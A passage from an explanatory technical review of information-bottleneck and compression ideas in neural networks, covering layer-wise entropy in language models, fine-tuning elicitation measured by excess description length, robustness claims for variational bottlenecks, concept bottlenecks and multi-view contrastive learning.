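With back-off, the line isn't even a limit, because the data processing inequality applies only when all of T's information about Y comes through X. Here T depends on up to 512 tokens, while X contains at most four. Suppose that each text repeats two random digits, such as 010101 or 1111, and that T stores the digit before the current one. That digit is always the same as the next one, so T has 1 bit of information about the next token. It has none about the current token, because the two digits were chosen independently. This excellent representation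 would lie far above the line. Some of the four-token estimates do cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to noise.

Small samples also push the estimates towards the line. If every four-token sequence occurred only once, each value of X and each value of Y would have a single activation vector. The averages of H(T|X=x) and H(T|Y=y) would then be identical, and I(X;T) would equal I(T;Y) for any network, even an untrained one. Many three- and four-token sequences do occur only once in a sample of at most 5 million positions. This could explain much of why models appear closer to optimal when the sequences are longer. It also affects the three-token plot in which finished models from different families cluster near the line.

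The same bias weakens the conclusion that models mostly encode local context. When a sequence occurs only once, the calculation attributes all the information in its activation vector to that sequence, including information from hundreds of earlier tokens. The benchmark correlations in the table are less affected because they use single tokens, which recur far more often.

### Do the objections to binning apply again?

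Soft entropy has no sharp bin edges, so a tiny change in an activation can't move it into a different bin. But the smoothing in step 4 acts like noise. The estimate is exactly the information you would gain about X in the sample from seeing one of the 100 directions drawn at random with that step's probabilities. The network never makes such a draw, and its next layer receives the full vector. So, as with the binned tanh networks, a fall in the estimate doesn't establish that the network has lost information.

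The estimate misses a large amount of information. The highest one-token value for any finished model was 0.15 of the maximum, which is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, so it was about 1 bit. The identity of a token in ordinary text carries roughly ten bits, and the early layers start from a different vector for each token.

Geometry alone can also lower the estimate. Suppose two tokens have perpendicular activation vectors of length 1, and training adds to both the same vector of length 10, which is perpendicular to each. Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.99, so the method can barely distinguish them, but the next layer can still separate them by subtracting the common vector.

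The thesis tested soft entropy on samples from normal distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, where the exact entropy is known. Soft entropy was more accurate than binning and slightly less accurate than a slower method based on clustering. These tests give limited support for using it on language models, whose activations have thousands of dimensions and may not follow a normal distribution.

*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) studied small networks with two-valued units, under conditions that make the estimates reliable, and also concluded that compression doesn't necessarily indicate better generalization. For OLMo2, the safest reading is that the directions of the activations first spread out during training and later became more alike within the sample. This change is real and may matter for performance, but it doesn't establish optimal compression.

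### Why middle layers can be more useful

Averaging over layers hides differences between them. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer's activations as features for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle.

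They related this to matrix-based entropy, which measures how evenly a text's activations spread over different directions:

S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the activations' total squared length that lies along the i-th principal direction. In Pythia, S dipped in the middle layers, and the dip deepened during training. Skean and colleagues interpret this dip as an information bottleneck that filters out noise.

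However, the middle layers were also better in BERT and in Mamba, which has a different architecture, although BERT's entropy stayed high throughout and Mamba's changed little. The middle layers can therefore be better without a dip in entropy. Lower entropy isn't always an advantage either. A version of Qwen 2.5 with extra training in mathematics and step-by-step reasoning had higher entropy than the original.

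Four of five image models improved all the way to the final layer. The fifth, which was trained to predict the next part of an image from the earlier parts, had both a dip and its best layer in the middle. This suggests that the training task matters more than whether the data are text or images.

A single token can cause the whole dip. If 100 tokens have perpendicular activation vectors of length 1, S is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. If the first vector grows to length 100, S drops to 0.14 bits, although the other 99 vectors are unchanged. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that this happens in real models. The activation vector of the marker at the start of the text grows, often to thousands of times its earlier length, in the same layers where entropy falls. When they removed the component that enlarges this vector in a Llama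 3 model, normalized entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

Given the cause that the experiment identifies, the dip is poor evidence that the model has discarded information about the other tokens. Soft entropy is less sensitive to this effect because it scales every vector to length 1 and the marker is only one of hundreds of tokens.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the advantage of middle layers in larger models, where the best results came from layers between 25% and 75% of the way through. Next-token prediction, by contrast, kept improving up to the final layer. Both results make sense if the last layers specialize in the next token and lose features useful for other tasks. In bottleneck terms, the best layer depends on the choice of Y. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think compression itself helps with tasks such as classification. A direct test would be to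 remove the enormous vector and see whether the middle layers lose their advantage.

A result from biology fits their account less well. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) found the same kind of dip in Evo, a model trained on DNA, beginning at layer 11. It chose layer 10, just before the compression began, as the best source of features.

### How much does fine-tuning add?

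Measurements of activations do not show when a model acquired an ability. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, can teach a model a new ability or bring out one it already had, and accuracy may rise equally in both cases. The difference matters for safety because someone with few resources might be able to bring out a dangerous ability the model already has.

To distinguish the two, Donoway and colleagues use excess description length (EDL), the prequential code length minus what the final model would need for as many new labels:

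EDL = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁) − n × test loss

Here n is the number of training labels, and θᵢ₋₁ stands for the model's weights after training on the first i − 1 of them.

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and its loss on new examples falls from 1 bit to 0.1 bits. If the loss falls after 10 labels, the code length is 10 × 1 + 990 × 0.1 = 109 bits, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits leaves an EDL of 9 bits. If it falls after 500 labels, the EDL is 450 bits. The final model is equally good in both cases, but in the first case fine-tuning drew very little information from the labels, which suggests that the model already had most of the ability.

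Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is non-negative on average, provided that no training step is expected to increase the loss on new data. Overfitting can break this condition. They also describe EDL per label as an upper limit on the improvement in loss, but their own equation makes it a lower limit:

improvement = (initial loss − average loss during training) + EDL/n

The first term can't be negative under the same condition. In the 10-label case, EDL/n is 0.009 bits, while the loss improves by 0.9 bits.

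A yes-or-no label gives at most 1 bit of information on average about which rule generated the data, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable. Their claim that a label can give many bits is true only of rare labels. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes" for some input, a "yes" identifies the rule and gives 10 bits, but it occurs in only one case in 1,024. A few examples are therefore enough to identify the rule mainly when pre-training has already left few plausible rules.

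In experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a model trained on simple stories, EDL per token fell steadily as the amount of data grew if fine-tuning brought out an existing ability. When fine-tuning taught a new ability, EDL per token first rose. A simplified model may explain the rise. If a task involves 100 separate concepts and each example covers one at random, seeing them all takes about 519 examples on average, and until then each new concept makes the earlier ones more useful.

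In the most convincing experiment, teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand reduced the information it later needed for a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100. Shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero, as expected.

Similarly, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. At 32 bits each, 100 weights take 3,200 bits, so a change with a very short description can produce as much as half of the improvement. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of weights.

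EDL still depends on the training algorithm, since a higher learning rate can shorten or lengthen the code even when the starting model is the same. It also depends on which tokens count as labels. A model may quickly learn to begin every reply with "The answer is", which adds to EDL without showing any new ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer.

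## Does training for compression give better representations?

Most of the evidence so far has come from networks whose training did not reward compression. Another approach is to add compression to the training loss and check whether the representations improve. For the information bottleneck, this requires approximating I(X;T) and I(T;Y), because neither can be computed exactly for inputs such as photographs.

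### The variational information bottleneck

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both quantities with bounds that a network can compute. The first obstacle is p(y|t), the true forecast from the representation, which depends on every input that could have produced t. They train a decoder q(y|t) to stand in for it. Forecasting with the wrong distribution can only raise the average log loss, so

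I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − average of −log₂ q(y|t)

The second obstacle is p(t), which requires averaging the encoder over all inputs. A fixed distribution π(t) takes its place, which gives the same upper bound as the variational autoencoder's rate:

I(X;T) ≤ average of D(p(t|x)‖π(t))

In the medical example, the code {1,2} and {3,4} keeps 1 bit about the reading and 0.278 bits about the illness. If π gives the first symbol a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the upper bound on the information about the reading is 1.32 bits. If the decoder forecasts 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the lower bound on the information about the illness is 0.214 bits. Both errors make the code look worse than it is, so the true objective is never higher than the loss.

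H(Y) doesn't depend on the network, which leaves the loss

average of D(p(t|x)‖π(t)) + β × average of −log₂ q(y|t)

The second term is the usual loss of a classifier. For each unit of T, the encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and the unit's value is

t = μ(x) + σ(x) ε

where ε is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This step, the reparameterization trick, keeps the randomness separate from the weights, so the usual gradient methods can adjust μ and σ. With the same normal distribution as π, a unit with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 2.8 bits, exactly as a weight did in Hinton and van Camp's code. They put the noise in the weights, whereas the variational bottleneck puts it in the activations.

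On handwritten digits, the method had an error rate of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for the same kind of network without a penalty and 1.17% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The difference between 1.13% and 1.17% is only four of the 10,000 test images. The error was lowest when the upper bound on I(X;T) was between about 10 and 100 bits. Below a β of roughly 100, the representation held too little information to distinguish ten digits, and the error rose sharply. In theory, any β above 1 should give the same solution when each image has one correct label, so the method's approximations evidently affect the results.

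For ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues trained a classifier on features from a network that was already 80.4% accurate. With a compression penalty, the classifier used about 45 bits per image and reached 80.12% accuracy. Without the penalty, it used more than 10,000 bits and reached 78.87%. Compression therefore improved their classifier, but did not make it more accurate than the network that supplied the features.

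### Robustness that came from weak attacks

The most striking claim made for the variational bottleneck in 2016 was that it resists adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. An attacker usually follows the gradient of the loss to find the most harmful change. In one test on ImageNet, the attack tried to make the classifier label 30 photographs as soccer balls. It always succeeded against ordinary networks. Against the variational bottleneck, it failed on 13 photographs even with much larger changes to the images, although it changed the predicted class of all 30.

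Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) tested the claim with stronger attacks in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. On handwritten digits, they again found large gains against an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. But the gains persisted even when the attacker could change every pixel by half its range. Such an attacker can turn every image solid grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. The gradients were therefore leading the attack in poor directions, a problem known as gradient obfuscation. A 40-step attack with smaller changes, repeated from enough random starting points, reduced accuracy to zero.

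Korshunova and colleagues also tested a related method on CIFAR-10 that lets π depend on the label, so that it penalizes only the information in T that is irrelevant to Y. Ordinary networks had zero accuracy under the strongest attacks. Some networks trained with this method did better, but the results depended heavily on the random seed, and the researchers considered the evidence inconclusive.

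They also built a problem with two features. The sign of the first always gives the label, so that one bit is enough for perfect prediction. The sign of the second gives the label 90% of the time. The first feature ranges up to 10 in size and the second only up to 1, so the second is much easier to alter. The trained bottleneck still relied partly on the second feature, which an attacker could exploit. The exact optimum would have ignored the second feature, so an approximate method can lack the robustness expected from the principle.

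Later claims of robustness need the same care. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) reports robustness gains and says its method passed four checks, such as whether stronger attacks do more damage. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a different noise-based defence that passed a similar checklist even though its robustness came mainly from gradient obfuscation. The paper recommends adding attacks that average over the network's noise.

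### From noisy weights to invariant representations

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, give a reason to expect compression to produce another kind of robustness. They define a nuisance N as anything that affects the input but is independent of the target, such as the lighting in a photograph. If T is sufficient for Y, then

I(T;N) ≤ I(X;T) − I(X;Y)

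T depends on Y and N only through X, so it can hold at most I(X;T) bits about the two together. A sufficient T holds I(X;Y) bits about Y. Since N is independent of Y, at most the remaining I(X;T) − I(X;Y) bits can be about N.

In the version of the medical example where readings 1 and 2 always mean illness and 3 and 4 never do, a full copy of the input holds 3 bits if the paper is also red or blue at random. One bit records whether the patient is ill, and the other two record the nuisances, which are the paper's colour and the exact reading within its group. The coarse code holds only the first bit, so it contains no information about either nuisance. More generally, when the input determines the label, a sufficient representation is invariant to all nuisances if and only if it is minimal.

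Achille and Soatto then propose to limit the information in the weights instead of the activations:

minimize I(θ;S) + β × bits for the training labels

Here θ stands for the weights and S for the training set. In practice, training uses an upper bound on I(θ;S) in its place. As with the 4,096 inputs, memorizing random labels should be worthwhile only when β is above 1. Three kinds of network, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, switched between guessing and memorizing near β = 1. With the true labels, a network could fit the data at much lower β without badly overfitting.

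Their method multiplies each weight by a random factor. More of this noise leaves less information about the training data in the weights and also blurs the layer's output, which links the information in the weights to the information in the activations. For one linear layer, under assumptions about the noise and the inputs, they prove that an increasing function of the information in the weights closely approximates I(X;T) plus a measure of how strongly the units depend on one another. For a deep network, they prove only an upper bound on I(X;T).

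Achille and Soatto's argument supports training with imprecise weights, but it does not extend to short descriptions in general. The copying encoder takes almost no bits to describe, yet it keeps the whole input. This is consistent with their argument because a weight of exactly 1, though easy to describe, has high information content under their measure, since it allows no noise.

They tested the prediction on handwritten digits partly covered by ten small squares in random positions. As they reduced the information in the weights, the estimated information about the squares' positions fell, while the information about the digit stayed constant. This matches the prediction, although the estimate came from another trained network and is not guaranteed to be accurate.

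### Concept bottlenecks

A more recent application is building models that people can inspect. A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes that a person can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wings, then predicts the species from these attributes alone. A user can correct a wrong attribute and see how the prediction changes. These corrections work less well if the attributes' numerical values also carry other information about the image, a problem called concept leakage.

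In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalize the information the concept layer holds about the image. The table gives results on photographs of birds for the version that estimates this information directly. The leakage score measures impurity within individual concepts, and lower is better. "Hard" concepts are yes or no, and "soft" ones can take values in between.

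| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, with penalty | Leakage, plain | Leakage, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, trained jointly | 65.0% | 65.5% | 4.31 | 2.56 |
| Hard, trained independently | 64.4% | 69.1% | 3.77 | 3.69 |
| Soft, trained jointly | 70.8% | 72.6% | 4.69 | 2.00 |
| ProbCBM | 71.8% | 73.4% | 4.30 | 2.57 |
| IntCEM | 75.9% | 77.3% | 8.74 | 6.07 |
| AR-CBM | 76.1% | 77.4% | 3.90 | 2.72 |

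Leakage fell clearly in five of the six models. A network without a concept layer was 91.9% accurate, so most of the accuracy gap remains.

Galliamov and colleagues say that models with the penalty consistently do better, but on AwA2, a set of animal photographs, accuracy fell in 7 of 14 comparisons, mostly by less than one percentage point. On a third set, aPY, most models improved, and the accuracy of the soft, jointly trained model rose from 79.7% to 86.0%.

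It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from compression. The largest gain in accuracy on birds, 4.7 points, came with almost no change in leakage. In some cases, the plain model held less information about the image than the model with the penalty. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that plain models compress too indiscriminately and lose useful features. But the models with the penalty also have a slightly different, random encoder, and tests of six penalty strengths were inconclusive. Testing the new encoder without the penalty would help to separate the effect of the encoder from that of the penalty.

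### Training a transformer to have a short description

Anyone who trains for a short description must first choose a code for the weights, and a code that misses some kind of regularity gives the network no reason to use it. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, look for a code without this weakness for the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Their ideal is

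minimum over f of [K(f) − log₂ p(labels | inputs, f)]

where f is any computable predictor and K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity. For any data set, no other two-part code is shorter than this by more than a constant. But a finite transformer can't run every program.

Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a family of ever larger transformers. In their construction, extra tokens at the start of the input hold a program, and the other weights act as an interpreter that runs it. Longer programs need more of these tokens. A 500-bit program then gives a transformer that can be described in 500 bits plus a constant. Extra layers let the program run longer and add nothing to the description if all layers share the same weights. As the transformers grow, the shortest description comes within a constant of the ideal. They call such a family of codes asymptotically optimal.

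They then prove the same guarantee for a code that ordinary gradient methods can train. It resembles Hinton and van Camp's code with noisy weights, but π is a mixture of several normal distributions that training can adjust, so weights take few bits to encode if they cluster around a few shared values.

The test task was to decide whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. Transformers usually fail at this on sequences longer than those in training. Shaw and colleagues compared random starting weights with weights they had built by hand to solve the task.

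| Starting weights | Training minimizes | Bits for weights | Bits for training labels | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Label loss only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| By hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks fit the training data perfectly. The solution that generalizes has a description about 3,000 times shorter than the one training found from a random start, so the objective strongly favours it, but the optimizer didn't reach it. In a smaller network with the same problem, the mixture had collapsed to a single peak, while the hand-built solution used several narrow ones.

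The experiment covers one simple task with a known rule, and the guarantee allows a constant that could be large for real data. Even so, it separates two explanations for why training for a short description can give a poor network, which are usually hard to tell apart. The cause may be the search for a short description rather than the principle of preferring one.

### A good code for the wrong task

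Even a perfectly optimized code would keep only the information its objective rewards. In the medical example, suppose someone later wants to know whether the reading was odd. The answer is 1 bit of information, and the code {1,2} and {3,4} keeps none of it, because each group contains one odd and one even reading. The code {1,3} and {2,4} keeps the whole bit but only 0.029 bits about the illness. By the data processing inequality, no later step can recover the bit that the first code discarded.

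Achille and Soatto's result leads to the same loss. When the reading determines the illness, oddness is independent of the illness, so it counts as a nuisance. Likewise, a representation that is invariant to lighting is useless for judging the lighting. Achille and Soatto leave the use of a representation for a different task to future work.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, measured this effect in classifiers trained on the labels of CIFAR-10. They added a term that rewards high I(X;T), the opposite of the bottleneck penalty, and then trained linear classifiers on the representation for other data sets. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 93.3% to 93.2%, while accuracy rose from 46.1% to 53.2% on photographs of flowers and from 93.1% to 94.5% on traffic signs. *Discriminability-Transferability Trade-Off* (2022) also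 attributes poor performance on new data sets to excessive compression on the original one.

### A second view in place of the label

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels, often for tasks that nobody has chosen yet. The bottleneck then lacks a target. A common solution is to use two views of the same thing, X₁ and X₂, such as two random crops of one photograph or the picture and sound of a video. As Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun explain, the second view takes the place of the label. The encoder of X₁ should keep what helps to predict X₂ and discard the rest:

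minimize I(X₁;T|X₂) − β I(X₂;T)

This makes sense only if whatever later tasks need is in both views. The multi-view assumption, which Sridharan and Kakade introduced in 2008, states this as

I(Y;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε and I(Y;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε

for a small ε. Once you have one view, the other adds almost nothing about Y. If the two views share only the label information, the method recovers the ordinary bottleneck without ever seeing a label. If the views are identical, it has no grounds for discarding anything.

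Suppose a clinic tests each patient twice. The two readings always fall in the same group, {1,2} or {3,4}, but are otherwise independent, and the illness depends on the first reading as before. The group is all that the readings share, so the minimal code for predicting the second from the first is {1,2} and {3,4}. Wang and colleagues prove that what such a code loses about a task is exactly I(X₁;Y|X₂):

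I(X₁;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X₁;Y|X₂)

For the illness, this gives 0.325 = 0.278 + 0.047, so the assumption holds with a small ε. For predicting whether the first reading was odd, it gives 1 = 0 + 1, so the assumption fails completely. If the two readings instead agreed only on being odd or even, the code would be {1,3} and {2,4}, and it would lose information about the illness. The choice of views therefore determines which information the code keeps, much as the choice of Y does.

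The formula also assumes that T contains nothing missing from X₂. This is true here, but if the views are merely correlated, even a minimal code may have to keep some information the views don't share.

Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, show that when the assumption holds, linear functions of the learned representation are nearly optimal for the later task. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, argue that the best views share the information relevant to the task and as little else as possible. Finding them therefore requires some knowledge of the task. In the paper's experiments, stronger random changes to the images reduced the shared information and improved classification.

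### When the views leave out what matters

The information shared by a video's picture and sound may be enough to identify an object but not to track it, because the sound doesn't reveal exactly where the object is. Similarly, if training creates two views of an image by changing its colours at random, the views no longer share the original colours, which a later task may need.

Contrastive learning trains a model to give two views of the same image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. It usually has no explicit compression penalty, but Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun suggest that it compresses anyway, because each view's representation is easier to predict from the other's if it leaves out whatever the two views don't share.

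Wang and colleagues tested whether this hurts. They trained SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, on CIFAR-10 with random crops, flips and colour changes. In a second version, they also trained the representation to allow reconstruction of the input, which should raise I(X;T). They then trained a linear classifier on each representation.

| Images in the test | SimCLR | SimCLR with reconstruction |
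|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 29.5% | 33.7% |
| Flowers | 42.8% | 54.2% |
| Traffic signs | 92.4% | 95.8% |

Adding a reconstruction term, which makes the representation keep more of the input, made no difference on the original CIFAR-10 images but improved accuracy on the other data sets. Without it, longer training improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and reduced it on the others. Giving the term a very large weight lowered accuracy again. With training on ImageNet, the gains were mostly smaller, perhaps because more varied images already require a richer representation. Accuracy on Flowers, for example, rose only from 93.5% to 94.5%.

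These results fit the theory, but Wang and colleagues did not measure I(X;T). Reconstruction could also help by arranging the same information in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily.

Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun note that when the assumption fails, training should maximize I(X;T) instead of minimizing it. Without a label or a reliable second view, there is no way to tell which details are safe to discard. They expect the assumption to become less useful as single models are used for more tasks.

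Newer work tries to relax the assumption that the views share all the information needed for prediction. *Factorized Contrastive Learning* (2023) argues that standard contrastive learning struggles to capture information found in only one view, and gives examples from medical sensors and robots, where touch and vision each provide information that the other lacks. *Towards Comprehensive Information-theoretic Multi-view Learning* (2025) drops the assumption and learns one compressed representation of what the views share and another for each view's own predictive information.

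*Structured Latent Modeling for Supervised Multimodal Information Decomposition* (2026) separates the assumption from one that researchers often combine with it, namely that the views are independent once Y is known. Two medical tests that make independent errors satisfy the second assumption but not the first. If each test is right 80% of the time for an illness that half of the patients have, one test gives 0.278 bits of information about the illness and the other adds a further 0.18. A method that kept only what the tests share would lose some of this information.

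*Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (October 2026) still derives its training objective from the original assumption, which it calls an "idealized principle", but acknowledges that whether the assumption holds depends on the views and the tasks.
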